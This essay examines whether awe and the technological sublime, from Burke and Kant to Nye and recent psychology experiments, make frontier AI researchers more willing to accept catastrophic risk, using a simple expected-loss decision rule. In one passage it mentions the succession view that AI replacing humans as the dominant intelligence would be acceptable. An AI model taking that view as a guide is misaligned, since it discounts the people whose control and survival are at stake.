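# Awe, the technological sublime and AI researchers' tolerance for catastrophic risk

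## What awe, the sublime and risk tolerance mean

Awe is the emotion people feel before something so vast that they must revise their understanding to take it in. Storms, mountains and machines can all arouse it. Historians call the experience the technological sublime when its object is a human-made machine or structure. Nineteenth-century Americans wrote about steamboats and railways in language they had earlier kept for waterfalls, and some people who build artificial intelligence now talk about it in a similar way.

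This suggests the hypothesis that people who build powerful technology feel reverence toward it, and that this reverence makes them more willing to accept a chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The builders of most interest are researchers at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

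It is fairly easy to document that builders feel awe, but much harder to show that awe changes their decisions, since a person can feel awe and make a dangerous decision without either causing the other. For awe to explain a decision, the person must have felt it before deciding, had some idea of the danger, and been likely to choose differently without the feeling. No published study appears to have measured awe and risk decisions together in AI researchers, so most of the evidence is indirect.

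### Burke and Kant on the safe observer

The idea of the sublime is older than the psychology of awe. A Greek treatise from about the first century, traditionally credited to Longinus, used the term for grand speech and writing, and extended it to landscape. Next Nature's *The Technological Sublime* (2011) quotes the treatise's claim that nature gave human beings an "unconquerable passion" for whatever is great and more divine than themselves. Few people read the treatise before a Basel printer issued it in 1554 and Boileau translated it into French in 1674.

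In *A Philosophical Enquiry into the Origin of our Ideas Of the Sublime* (1757), the Irish writer Edmund Burke tied the sublime to terror. He held that anything that suggests pain or danger can produce the sublime, because ideas of pain move us more than ideas of pleasure do. But he thought danger pleases only at a distance and is "simply terrible" when it comes too close. He used "delight" for the agreeable feeling that depends on pain or danger being absent, and called whatever excites that delight sublime.

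Burke argued that a spectator has to be out of immediate danger to enjoy a terrible sight, but that safety is not what the spectator enjoys. He compared this to one man killing another with a sword, where both must have been alive beforehand but their being alive did not cause the killing. Burke also thought that nobody is wicked enough to want London destroyed by fire or earthquake, but that if it happened, crowds would come from all parts to see the ruins. Fascination with a disaster is therefore different from willingness to cause it, and the hypothesis that awe leads to recklessness needs a further step to connect them.

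Burke's account of astonishment suggests one way awe could affect risk tolerance. In the second part of the *Enquiry*, which the textbook chapter LOUIS's *Edmund Burke* reprints, he wrote that astonishment is the strongest effect of the sublime, and that its object fills the mind so completely that the mind can neither attend to anything else nor reason about the object. Astonished people might well judge risks badly. But astonishment passes quickly, and the decision to build a dangerous technology usually takes months or years of meetings, so the feeling would have to recur or leave a lasting conviction to affect it.

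Burke also believed that knowledge weakens the sublime, because ignorance makes us admire things and we fear a danger much less once we know its full extent. He thought usefulness weakens it too. An ox is very strong but, unlike a bull, has no grandeur, because it is harmless and useful. On this account, an engineer who understands and controls a machine should feel little awe of it. Builders would be most likely to feel awe when a machine exceeds their understanding or control, and those same conditions make it dangerous. That alone could explain any correlation between awe and risky projects.

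Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), turned Burke's observation about distance into a formal condition. Kant separated the mathematical sublime, which comes from size beyond what the imagination can take in, from the dynamical sublime, which comes from power. Nature is dynamically sublime when we regard it as a might that has no dominion over us. We can find a thing fearful without being afraid of it, by imagining that we tried to resist it and seeing that resistance would be hopeless. A person who is really afraid runs away and cannot admire it. Volcanoes and hurricanes attract us more the more fearful they look, provided that "our own position is secure". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant’s Theory of the Sublime* (2023) gives the example of a hurricane on television, which reminds viewers that they can die but will not kill them today.

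For Kant, the pleasure of the sublime comes from discovering something in ourselves that nature's power does not reach. A storm can destroy a person's body, but it cannot make them give up a moral principle. In *The Sublime*, the philosopher Melissa Merritt reads Kant as holding that, strictly speaking, only the human calling to perfect our reason is sublime, and that mountains and storms only prompt us to think of it.

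Kant anticipated the objection that if the danger is not serious, the inner strength we admire in ourselves may not be serious either. He replied that we delight only in having this capacity, which is real, and that we still have a duty to develop and use it. So someone who feels equal to a storm while watching from behind a window has not yet shown any courage. Kant also reported that a peasant in the Savoy Alps called everyone who loved snowy mountains a fool. He was not sure the peasant was wrong about travellers who faced the dangers of the mountains as a fad.

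Both philosophers describe a person who believes they are safe, and that belief can be wrong. Someone watching a hurricane from a solid shelter is usually as safe as they feel. But there is no shelter from a technology whose failure might kill everyone, so a builder who enjoys its power has presumably judged the danger small or remote, or has stopped thinking about it. This is the most promising link between the sublime and risk, but the enjoyment may not be what lowers the builder's estimate of the danger. If people must feel safe to experience the sublime, the builder may enjoy the technology because they already thought the danger was low for other reasons.

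### From waterfalls to machines

Twentieth-century historians of the United States applied the idea to technology. According to The Frailest Thing's *American Technological Sublime*, Perry Miller, a scholar of early American thought, first developed the notion, briefly, in *The Life of the Mind in America*. Miller found near-religious veneration in early accounts of new machines, and wrote that the steamboat was "chiefly a subject of ecstasy for its sheer majesty and might". The literary critic Leo Marx also used the idea briefly in *The Machine in the Garden*. Marx's student David Nye published a whole book on it, *American Technological Sublime*, in 1994.

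Sousa, in *Technology as a social collective experience of nation building*, explains that Nye studied what crowds felt at canal openings, bridge celebrations and world's fairs more than what philosophers wrote. Nye treated trains and telegraphs as a machine version of Kant's dynamical sublime, and bridges, dams and skyscrapers as a version of the mathematical sublime. Nye added an industrial sublime for the great factories and an electrical sublime for the city lit up at night. The physical shock mattered too. Patheos' *Technological Sublime* (2011) quotes Nye comparing the steam locomotive, which shook the ground and filled the air with smoke and sparks, to the Saturn rocket, which did much the same on a larger scale.

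Admiring a machine differs from admiring a waterfall because people made the machine. *An Unexpected Foray Into Awe* (2017), a blog essay on the book, quotes Nye on the consequences. Everyone's imagination fails equally when faced with nature's immensity, and the experience teaches human limits. A locomotive's overwhelming power belongs to particular people, so awe at it celebrates human reason. Nye writes that this awe "granted special privilege to engineers and inventors". It separates those who understand and control machines from those who do not. It also teaches no lesson about limits, because machines that amaze one generation bore the next, which then wants something larger or faster.

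So awe might encourage risk even if the builders feel no awe themselves. If the public reveres engineers, it may question them less, and they may go ahead with things that a more sceptical public would have stopped. That would be an effect of awe on oversight, whereas the hypothesis concerns the builders' own feelings. Nye says less about those, since most of the book is about spectators. But Sousa quotes Nye's remark that nineteenth-century engineers and inventors were "hardly rational technicians" and often held transcendental ideas, so the builders apparently felt some awe too.

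Nye also observed that the people who enjoyed the new view, from a train window or the top of a tower, could not see how creating it had harmed other people. Reviewers noticed early that his evidence is weak support for the idea that awe hides harm. Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford, complained in Times Higher Education's *Sublime interventions* (1995) that Nye had neglected the dangers of the same machines. Steamboats that Americans called sublime had disastrous boiler explosions, and after the Civil War tens of American railway bridges collapsed each year, with loss of life. Sousa suspects that Nye found little resistance to new technology partly because the sublime was his theme. A historian who collects occasions of awe cannot learn from them whether awe silenced fear or whether frightened people stayed at home.

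Nye argued that the atomic bomb marks the limit of the technological sublime, because a weapon that might end the human species leaves no safe place to admire it from and destroys the sense of shared achievement. Yet he also described tourists who evidently felt safe enough to travel to Nevada to watch nuclear tests.

### What psychologists mean by awe

Psychologists paid little attention to awe until 2003, when Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* that every clear case involves both perceived vastness and a need for accommodation. The second means that the person cannot fit the experience into their existing understanding of the world.

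Greater Good Science Center's *The Science of Awe*, a review of the research up to 2018, describes vastness as anything much larger than the self or its ordinary experience, whether physical or not, including a person's fame or authority and a complex scientific theory. Accommodation is the psychologist Jean Piaget's term for changing mental structures that cannot absorb something new. A surprise party requires a little accommodation, as the guest of honour works out why there were bags of ice in the freezer, but it is not vast, so it produces surprise without awe. The definition of awe includes a *need* for accommodation, which people may fail to meet. Keltner and Haidt thought this could partly explain why awe is sometimes enlightening and sometimes terrifying.

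They also listed five things that colour the experience: threat, beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural. Threat-based awe, which includes fear and a sense of powerlessness, matters most for dangerous technology. The review's examples are an electrical storm and a leader like Hitler. The review warns that the five are theoretical proposals that nobody has validated by experiment. An account of awe from the University of Oxford describes a study in which Chinese participants reported more fear than Americans did.

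Research on awe also repeatedly describes the small self, the feeling that oneself and one's concerns are insignificant, and self-transcendence, the feeling of belonging to something greater than oneself. These feelings often occur together, but they could affect decisions about risk differently. Feeling insignificant may make a person care less about dying, whereas someone who feels bound to others may care more about what happens to those people.

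Awe in this sense is broader than the sublime because Keltner and Haidt, unlike Burke and Kant, do not require the observer to be safe. A sailor in a sinking ship can feel awe at the storm but cannot, on Kant's account, judge it sublime. The sublime might therefore go with low estimates of danger, since it comes with a sense of security, while threat-based awe comes with fear and might go with high ones. A researcher who says they are "in awe" of a model could mean either.

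According to the review, people who are more open to new experience or more comfortable with ambiguity appear more prone to awe. The same traits could plausibly draw a person to a research field with uncertain dangers. If so, awe and risk-taking would be correlated among researchers even if awe did not cause risk-taking.

### Feelings that are easy to mistake for awe

Scientists who explain why they continued dangerous work often describe a strong positive feeling about it, but much of the time that feeling is probably not awe.

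Technical sweetness, a phrase from the history of nuclear weapons, is delight in an elegant solution to a technical problem. A short proof or a neat piece of circuitry can be technically sweet while being small and perfectly intelligible. Part of the pleasure is that everything fits, which is nearly the opposite of a need for accommodation. Someone who feels this delight wants to see the solution work, and may have no reverence for the result. The distinction from awe matters because technical sweetness could lead a person to disregard danger just as effectively, so evidence of it is not evidence for the hypothesis about awe.

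Curiosity is the wish to find something out. Burke called it the simplest of the emotions and the most superficial, with an appetite that is sharp but easily satisfied. Once a curious researcher has an answer, they are content or move on to another question. Awe can continue after the question is answered, and it can be strongest when no answer is available.

Pride is harder to separate from awe. In principle, pride is about oneself and awe is about something else, so a person can be in awe of a rival's machine but hardly proud of it. But Burke noticed that contemplating terrible things "without danger" produces a feeling of swelling and triumph, because the mind claims some of the dignity of what it contemplates. Builders have a much stronger claim to that dignity than spectators do. The celebration of human reason that Nye describes also looks like both awe and collective pride. A builder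 who speaks reverently of what "we" have made may be expressing either, and telling which requires further evidence, such as how they speak of the same achievement by a competitor.

Excitement is a state of arousal, usually in expectation of something good. A product launch or a close football match can excite people without seeming vast or making them revise their picture of the world. Excitement often accompanies awe, but enthusiastic language alone does not show that someone felt awe.

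### A rule for deciding whether to go on

Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to go ahead with a project given their own estimate of its danger. Someone who goes ahead with a project they think is almost harmless may be badly wrong about the danger, but they are not being risk tolerant. Writing the choice down as a comparison helps keep the estimate separate from the willingness.

Let G be what a researcher gains by going on, and L the loss if there is a catastrophe, in the same units. Let p1 be the chance of catastrophe if the researcher goes on, and p0 the chance if they abstain. Going on is worth G − p1 × L. Abstaining is worth −p0 × L, because a catastrophe may happen anyway. Going on therefore comes out ahead when

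G > (p1 − p0) × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm from continuing. It depends on the *difference* the researcher makes to the danger, not on the overall level of danger.

Suppose L is 1,000 and p1 is 10%. If abstaining would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, to 9.9%, the expected loss from going on is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. If abstaining would lower it by 1 point, to 9%, the expected loss is 10. A researcher with a G of 5 should go on in the first case and stop in the second, but would answer "10%" on a survey in both cases.

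Researchers who think doom is likely may keep working because they believe leaving would change little, so their continued work does not by itself show high risk tolerance. A researcher who believes that their work makes AI safer has a p1 below p0, so their expected loss is negative and they should continue even if they gain nothing. Someone who puts the danger at only 2% but thinks it would vanish if they stopped has an expected loss of 20, twice the larger figure above, and is therefore accepting more risk despite being more optimistic.

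Few people do this arithmetic before going to work, and the rule doesn't specify whose loss counts. A researcher who counts only their own life will have a much smaller L than one who counts everybody's. The rule is useful because it shows which beliefs and values we would need to know before calling a decision reckless.

### Where awe could change the decision

Awe could act on the decision in four places, and they differ in what they would look like from outside.

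It could lower the estimated danger by making researchers feel safe, as Kant's condition suggests. Take a researcher who starts with a p1 of 10% and a p0 of 9%, for an expected loss of 10. If feeling safe halves both figures, the expected loss falls to 5. If the researcher feels safe only about their own laboratory, p1 might fall to 9.2% while p0 stays at 9%, and the expected loss falls to 2. Surveys of only the overall chance of catastrophe would almost entirely miss this four-fifths drop, because the researcher's overall estimate would have moved by less than a percentage point. This is a change in the estimate, not in risk tolerance, but the effect on the decision is the same.

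Awe could also increase G. A person who feels part of something immense may value the work far beyond its salary or practical uses. If the expected loss is 10, raising G from 5 to 12 gives the researcher a reason to continue rather than stop, even if their view of the danger stays the same.

The most unsettling possibility is that awe makes L smaller. If the small self extends from "my concerns are insignificant" to "human concerns are insignificant", a catastrophe will seem less bad. Cutting L from 1,000 to 200 reduces the expected loss from 10 to 2. Some people reach a similar conclusion by argument and hold the succession view, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans as the dominant form of intelligence. Kant offers a faint precedent, since he thought the sublime calls up a power to regard worldly goods, health and even life as small. But he meant one's own life, when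 one's highest principles are at stake, and his argument doesn't justify thinking lightly of other people's lives. Awe may even make L larger, since the Greater Good Science Center reports several studies in which it made people more generous and more connected to others.

Lastly, awe could change a person's attitude to unknown odds. The rule treats p1 and p0 as single numbers, but nobody has good grounds for such precise estimates about a technology without precedent. A researcher may be able to say only that abstaining would lower the danger by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, so the expected loss lies between 1 and 10. Many people show ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds over those with unknown odds. If G is 6, an ambiguity-averse researcher who gives most weight to the bad end of the range will stop, while one who is untroubled by ambiguity and uses the midpoint,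 5.5, will go on. If awe makes people more comfortable with not knowing, it could change the decision without changing G, L or the range. Experimenters have tested something close to this.

### The affect heuristic

What psychologists call the affect heuristic could explain both the lower estimate of danger and the larger perceived gain. It is the habit of relying on one's overall feeling about a thing when judging its particular qualities. People who like a technology tend to judge it safer and more useful than people who dislike it do.

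The riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. Alhakami and Slovic reported this inverse relation in 1994, and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common across technologies. The pattern is odd if people judge risk and benefit separately. In practice the two often rise together, because people have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. A single feeling behind both judgements would explain why people perceive the opposite relation.

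Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 statements on what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, from negative to positive. Across the statements, perceived benefit and perceived risk together accounted for 96.4% of the variation in overall value. Benefit was the stronger predictor (standardised weights of 0.71 and −0.50). Perceived likelihood was not significantly related to overall value.

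The survey treats overall value as the result of people's judgements of risk and benefit. Under the affect heuristic, a general feeling would instead shape those judgements, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish the two explanations. The participants were also members of the public. AI researchers know much more about the systems, which might make them less likely to judge by feeling or might merely give them better reasons for what they already feel.

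Awe does not always involve liking. If the heuristic is right, delighted awe should make a technology look safe and valuable, while threat-based awe, to the extent that fear dominates it, should make the same technology look dangerous and perhaps worthless. A researcher who feels both delight and fear could judge it anywhere between these extremes. The heuristic therefore supports the hypothesis only if the builders' awe is mostly pleasant.

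### Rival explanations

People have built dangerous things for reasons unrelated to reverence. Most of these reasons fit into the decision rule, and some would lead to exactly the same behaviour as awe. A person may also join a project for the salary and come to feel awe for it later, perhaps because reverence makes the choice easier to live with. Five other causes therefore need to be considered in every case.

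- Competition raises p0. If a rival company or country will build the thing anyway, abstaining hardly reduces the danger, and the expected cost of going on shrinks toward zero. This is a belief about other people, and it would lead someone who felt nothing for the machine to the same decision.
- Money raises G directly, through salaries and shares. It should weigh most with those who have most to gain, whether or not they are the ones who speak reverently.
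- A career adds reputation, colleagues and skills that may be worth little elsewhere. It explains staying better than joining, and it can keep a frightened person in place for years.
- Duty can be owed to an employer, a country at war, or the public. It includes the thought that a careful person had better hold the post than a careless one, which amounts to believing that p1 is lower than p0. People who act from duty may go on at a personal loss, and may find the work hateful.
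- Habituation is the dulling of fear by repetition. Each launch or test that ends without disaster makes the next one seem safer, even when the underlying danger is unchanged. From outside this looks very like the felt safety of the sublime, but it has a different history, because familiarity wears away awe as well as fear. If awe is the cause, people should be readiest to accept danger while the machine still astonishes them. If habituation is the cause, their readiness should grow as the machine becomes ordinary.

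## Experiments on awe, risk taking and uncertainty

People who feel awe at the technology they build usually also have a salary, rivals and a routine, so it is hard to tell whether awe or one of these influenced a decision. Experimenters can isolate the effect of awe by randomly choosing which participants to inspire with it, then comparing how much risk each group accepts. Only a few researchers have done this, mostly with students and paid online participants who stood to win or lose very little.

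### Paying for unknown odds

The most direct test comes from marketing research. In *The effects of awe-eliciting experiences on consumers' aversion to choice ambiguity*, Ahmmad, Harrold and colleagues (2024) tested whether awe makes shoppers more willing to choose things of uncertain quality. They used a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Jar A holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and Jar B holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The player names a colour, draws one ball without looking, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour.

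Jar B is no worse a bet than Jar A for someone who knows nothing about the mix, because the player picks the colour. If Jar B holds 80 red balls and 20 blue, a player who picks a colour by tossing a coin wins with probability ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5, and the probability is the same for any other mix. People still tend to pay more to draw from Jar A. Ahmmad and colleagues measured ambiguity aversion as the difference between the two prices, so someone who would pay $40 for Jar A and $30 for Jar B scores 10.

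They first showed 123 people a two-minute video of a flight through space, with music from the film *Interstellar*, and asked what they felt. The answers fell into two clusters, self-transcendence and smallness. The self-transcendence scale averages ratings of wonder, transcendence, joy, contentment and being part of something bigger. The smallness scale averages ratings of humility, a sense of vastness, and feeling small and insignificant.

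The jar experiment had 127 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Some watched the space video and the rest a control video of farm animals. On a seven-point scale, self-transcendence averaged 5.42 after the space video and 3.49 after the control, while smallness averaged 4.99 and 2.86. Everyone then stated the most they would pay for each imaginary ticket.

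Each extra point of self-transcendence was associated with $4.58 less ambiguity aversion, and each extra point of smallness with $4.73 more. With both feelings held constant, the space video was associated with $4.27 less ambiguity aversion, which was not statistically significant.

This last figure, which Ahmmad and colleagues call the main effect of awe, is what remains after accounting for the two feelings. The overall effect adds the changes that come through those feelings. The video raised self-transcendence by 1.93 points, which contributes 1.93 × −4.58 = −8.84, and smallness by 2.13 points, which contributes 2.13 × 4.73 = 10.07. Adding the remaining −4.27 gives about −3, so the awe group would pay roughly $3 less than the control group for known odds. Ahmmad and colleagues do not test this total, but with 127 people and widely varying bids it is probably indistinguishable from zero.

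In one of three further experiments, 68 people rated an Acer laptop against a Dell. Dell was the better-established brand, but the Acer had a slightly larger hard drive. People who felt more self-transcendence had a better opinion of the Acer (0.43 points on a seven-point scale for each point of feeling), while smallness and the video had no significant effect. Liking an Acer is only distantly related to accepting unknown odds. The statistics contain a mistake, because the range of plausible values for one effect runs from −0.94 to −0.01, but the estimate is +0.46. These numbers nearly match the ones from the jar experiment, which suggests a copying error.

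Another 63 people considered an imaginary painkiller. One trial had found serious side effects in 2 of every 1,000 users, and another in 14 of every 1,000. This is more like the problem of a builder whose advisers disagree about the danger. Each point of self-transcendence raised the intention to buy by 0.79 points, each point of smallness lowered it by 0.77, and the awe video raised it by 1.40 with both feelings held constant. For a person of average tolerance for ambiguity, the video's direct effect and its effects through the two feelings add up to about half a point on a seven-point scale. But nobody rated a drug with a known risk, so the results could reflect either comfort with ambiguity or a general readiness to buy medicine.

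The painkiller experiment also measured how well people tolerate ambiguity in general. The video had the strongest effects, in both directions, on people who tolerate ambiguity poorly. Among those who tolerate it well, the effect through self-transcendence disappeared. If comfort with ambiguity helps draw people into a field with uncertain dangers, awe may affect researchers less than it affects shoppers.

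The last experiment used real jars and prizes. In return for a free drink, 112 adults on a university campus watched one of the videos and then divided five tickets between a clear jar with known odds and a painted jar with unknown odds. Their choices decided which game they might play, and two people would win $50 gift cards. With self-transcendence and smallness held constant, the awe video shifted the difference between the jars by 3.01 tickets toward the painted jar, equivalent to moving about one and a half tickets. Each additional point of self-transcendence shifted the difference by half a ticket in the same direction. Smallness had no effect.

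This is the clearest effect in the series, but neither feeling explains it, so something else about the video must have mattered. The awe video opened with "ENJOY THIS AWESOME EXPERIENCE", while the control video left out "AWESOME". Viewers could have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, and each then sat at a table while an experimenter recorded where the tickets went.

Stirring music and images might also increase risk taking through arousal alone. Galentino, Bonini and Savadori (2017), in *Positive Arousal Increases Individuals’ Preferences for Risk*, found that people chose riskier lotteries more often when something pleasantly arousing accompanied the choice. Ahmmad and colleagues partly address this possibility with a pilot of 221 people, in which the awe videos produced no more excitement, happiness or fear than the control videos did.

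A harder problem is that the experimenters randomized which video people saw, but not whether they felt transcendent or small. Some people may be more trusting, and so both report more joy and contentment and be less bothered by unknown odds. The self-transcendence scale includes joy and contentment, so it may partly measure how much people liked the film. The affect heuristic would then predict the same result without any self-transcendence. To settle this, an experimenter would have to raise one feeling without changing the other. The samples are also small, with about thirty people per group in the laptop and painkiller experiments.

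### Exploring something unknown

Ellsberg's problem involves unknown odds, and awe might affect gambles with known odds differently. Richesin's (2024) doctoral dissertation at the University of Tennessee, *The Role of Awe in Risk-Taking and the Exploration of the Unknown*, examined both. In a survey of 398 psychology students, proneness to awe was correlated with traits related to knowledge and uncertainty, though apparently through competing pathways. In an experiment with 156 people, awe made no difference to "probabilistic risk-taking" compared with fear or curiosity. In another experiment, with 152 people, awe had a distinct effect on some measures of risk taking when participants explored an uncertain object. Richesin concludes that awe helps people explore what they are unsure about.

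The null result on gambles is weaker than it looks, because the comparison groups felt fear or curiosity. If those emotions also change how readily people gamble, awe could have a similar effect without producing a difference between the groups. The positive result could be due to chance, since awe changed only "some" measures, and the more measures an experiment includes, the more likely it is that at least one will show an effect by chance.

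Other findings conflict with the idea that awe makes people explore. Goclowska and Noordewier, in *How is State Awe Different from Interest and Curiosity?*, cite earlier findings that people in awe appreciate their present circumstances more than interested people do and feel less of a sense of exploration. Whether awe leads to exploration may depend on whether people have something to do. Richesin's participants had an object to explore, and a builder has a machine to work on.

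In eight experiments reported in *Inspired to Create*, Melanie Rudd and colleagues found that people who had felt awe were more likely than others to choose activities in which they made something, such as putting together their own snack instead of taking a ready-made one. They attribute this to a greater willingness to learn. If the effect holds for larger projects, awe would add to what a builder gains from going on (the G of the decision rule), regardless of the danger. However, making a snack is a much smaller task than building a reactor, and people have little reason to avoid making one.

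### When awe includes fear

Videos of space and reefs are beautiful and harmless, but people might also feel awe before a threat such as a tornado. In *The dark side of the sublime* (2017), Gordon and colleagues tested whether this threat-based awe is a distinct variant of the emotion. Negami's doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Investigating Positive and Threat-Based Awe in Natural and Built Environments* (2020), tested this again with 116 people and videos of natural phenomena. The threatening videos left viewers more afraid and more powerless than the pleasant ones did. Both kinds made viewers feel smaller than a neutral video did.

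Negami then tried to produce the same contrast with architecture, and could not. Most of the 100 participants felt positive awe at the buildings Negami had picked as threatening. Their safety in front of a screen, which Kant would point to, doesn't explain the difference, because the people who watched the natural threats were also safe. Perhaps the buildings were not frightening enough, or perhaps people find it harder to fear a huge thing when they know that other people designed it. One set of videos can't show which explanation is right, but if it is the second, builders would mostly feel positive awe about their own machines.

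Researchers also disagree about what threat-based awe is. Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022), in *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe*, argue that it is a mixed emotion rather than a purely negative one. A small dataset suggests one reason people differ in how threatening they find awe. For *Awe experiences associated with feelings of self-smallness lead to feeling more threatened*, 220 people wrote about an experience of awe or of happiness. Awe came with more threat in people who felt smaller and less in people who felt larger. Burke's spectator, who feels enlarged by the dignity of what he sees, belongs in the second group, and a builder who shares in a machine's power might too.

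Threat-based awe plausibly makes people cautious, because fear often seems to. In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and preferred safe options, while angry people were more optimistic and more willing to take risks. Happy people resembled the angry ones. Lerner and Keltner explained the pattern by how certain and how much in control each emotion makes people feel. Awe is hard to classify on this account because it is often as pleasant as happiness but involves a failure to understand, which is closer to the uncertainty of fear.

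Later results on fear are more mixed. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, showed 186 students one of three films and then asked them to value two lotteries with a £12 prize, one with even odds and one with unknown odds. A scene from *The Shining* made viewers much more afraid, but it lowered the average value of the first lottery by only 16 pence and of the second by 42 pence, and neither drop was significant. News footage about "mad cow disease", which aroused disgust as well as fear, lowered the value of the lottery with unknown odds by 59 pence, a significant drop. Only men showed such effects. Viewers who were more afraid did not give lower valuations. So even if a dangerous machine briefly frightens its builders, their choices may not change much.

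The neutral film in that experiment showed the Great Barrier Reef, whereas Ahmmad and colleagues used a film of coral reefs to induce awe in their painkiller experiment. The clips were different, and viewers in Ahmmad's first pilot rated the coral reef film about 6 out of 7 for awe. Still, the similarity shows how mild a stimulus can count as awe-inducing in this kind of research.

### Watching a rocket launch

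Most experimenters use nature to produce awe, but Cui, in *The awe-some paradox*, used a rocket launch. About half of the 356 participants watched an eight-minute video of the 2018 first flight of Falcon Heavy, a very large SpaceX rocket, while the others read a description of the flight with still pictures. Those who watched the video felt more awe, and people who felt more awe also felt smaller.

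People who felt smaller tended to find the launch more thought-provoking, which was linked to more interest in looking for information about science. They also tended to have less confidence in their ability to understand science, which was linked to less interest. Both effects were tiny (0.009 and −0.008), and together they left no measurable change in interest. As in the jar experiment, Cui varied only what people saw, so the links between awe, smallness and confidence are correlations. The video also lasted about three minutes longer than people typically took to read the text.

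Cui did not ask anyone about danger. But a spectator who comes away thinking "I could never understand this" may be more inclined to let engineers judge the danger, which would fit Nye's observation that awe at machines gives engineers a special standing. The effect of lost confidence on the engineers themselves is harder to predict. They might become more careful, or leave the question of safety to a colleague who seems more confident.

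According to a University of Rochester article on related work, the psychologist Jonathon McPhetres found that awe makes people more aware of gaps in their knowledge and more likely to try to fill them. Most people might do this by reading about science, but a researcher might run the next experiment, even if it is dangerous.

Cui also cites research suggesting that people who know a subject well may feel more awe at it, because they can grasp its scale. This would contradict Burke, who thought that knowledge dulls the sublime. If Burke was wrong, expertise does not protect builders from awe, and they may feel it more strongly than the volunteers in these experiments.

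### One life against the world

In one set of experiments, awe made people more willing to accept a death. Villar, Carrera and Oceja (2022), in *From aesthetics to ethics*, asked 216 students to imagine being a doctor during an outbreak of a deadly new flu. One patient has a gland whose hormone could cure the flu, but removing the gland would kill the patient. Half the students read the case in silence, and half while listening to music that earlier listeners had found amazing and elevating. In one version the operation would save the lives of many men and women, and in the other it would save the world.

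Students who agreed to operate then had to say what chance of success they required. The computer offered them a 10% chance, then 30% if they refused, and so on up to certainty. A student who would operate at 10% scored 100, and one who would never operate scored 0. Students who listened to the music averaged 57 when the aim was to save the world and 27 when it was to save many people. Those who read in silence averaged 38 and 35. So awe made students readier to kill a patient on poor odds when the aim was to save the world, but not when it was to save many people.

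Villar and colleagues attribute this to a motive they call quixoteism, the wish to improve the world as a whole by taking on hard challenges. In later experiments they compared the awe music with pleasant music and with rousing music, and varied how challenging the doctor's task was. They report the same general pattern across four experiments with 876 people, including one in which people decided whether to give real help. The comparison with rousing music makes simple arousal a less likely explanation.

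This dilemma is closer than the jars to the choice facing someone who thinks their technology will rescue humanity. A goal of that size could make many local harms seem acceptable. But the dilemma leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the builder of a dangerous machine may cause the catastrophe. The doctor sacrifices one life to end a catastrophe that is already under way, so the students never had to risk the world in order to save it. The feelings Villar and colleagues had in mind, such as being energetic, daring and ecstatic, are also closer to exhilaration than to a sense of vastness that one struggles to understand.

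### Six attempts to repeat earlier findings

Psychologists have had trouble reproducing the best-known effects of awe. In *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, Graziosi, Chirico and colleagues (2026) tried to study how three of these effects are related, but could not reproduce them.

Valdesolo and Graham reported in 2014 that awe increases agency detection, the tendency to see intention behind events. Piff, Dietze and colleagues reported in *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior* (2015), based on five studies with 2,078 people, that awe makes people feel smaller and act more generously and helpfully. Rudd and colleagues linked awe to well-being in 2012.

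Graziosi and colleagues first ran three experiments that used new combinations of methods and measures. They then repeated one experiment from each of the earlier papers as closely as they could, with two and a half times as many people.

| Study | People | Source of awe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | Video of Yosemite | Awe rose, but agency detection and generosity did not. Life satisfaction was slightly higher than in the neutral group only |
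| 2 | 570 | Writing about awe in nature | Awe rose, but none of the outcomes changed |
| 3 | 91 | Virtual reality flight from a building up into space | Awe rose compared with a white room, but none of the outcomes changed |
| 4 | 300 | The nature video from 2014 | Awe rose, but belief in God or supernatural control showed no overall change |
| 5 | 188 | The writing task from 2015 | Awe and the sense of something greater rose, but ethical choices did not change |
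| 6 | 263 | The 2012 story about climbing the Eiffel Tower | Awe did not reliably rise, and none of the outcomes changed |

The sixth study can't show what awe does, because its story produced hardly any. Readers rated their awe at 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for readers of a story about an ordinary tower. In the other five studies, people did feel awe but answered much like the other participants. Graziosi and colleagues suggest that some of the original findings were chance results from small samples, which averaged 107 people. Two of these researchers also worked with Valdesolo to repeat the 2014 experiment in person with about 300 people, and again did not find the effect.

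The first two studies also used a questionnaire to measure tolerance of uncertainty. On a six-point scale, the Yosemite group averaged 3.88, compared with 3.91 for people who had watched funny animals and 3.84 for people who had watched an interview about architecture. The writing task made no difference either. Valdesolo and Graham had thought that awe makes people less able to tolerate uncertainty, and that this is why they start to see intention behind events. If awe makes builders reckless by making them comfortable with unknown odds, it must instead increase their tolerance of uncertainty. Graziosi and colleagues found no effect in either direction among nearly 1,200 people.

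This does not refute Ahmmad and colleagues outright. People may describe their attitude to uncertainty as before and still bid differently on a jar. And if self-transcendence and smallness have opposite effects, the average could well be near zero. But an account that can explain an effect in either direction, or none, is difficult to test, and this one rests on samples of 63 to 127 people, about the size that had proved misleading before. Someone needs to repeat the jar experiment with several hundred people and without the word "awesome".

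Some effects look more reliable. Study 5 reproduced one result from the 2015 paper, the increase in what Piff and colleagues called the small self. However, the item used to measure it, "I felt the presence of something greater than myself", is at least as close to self-transcendence as to smallness. A more recent set of five studies, *Awe Promotes Perspective-Taking via Self-Transcendence* (2025), found that awe made people more likely to take another person's point of view, and that self-transcendence helped explain this even after controlling for smallness. In the fifth study, awe also increased cooperation.

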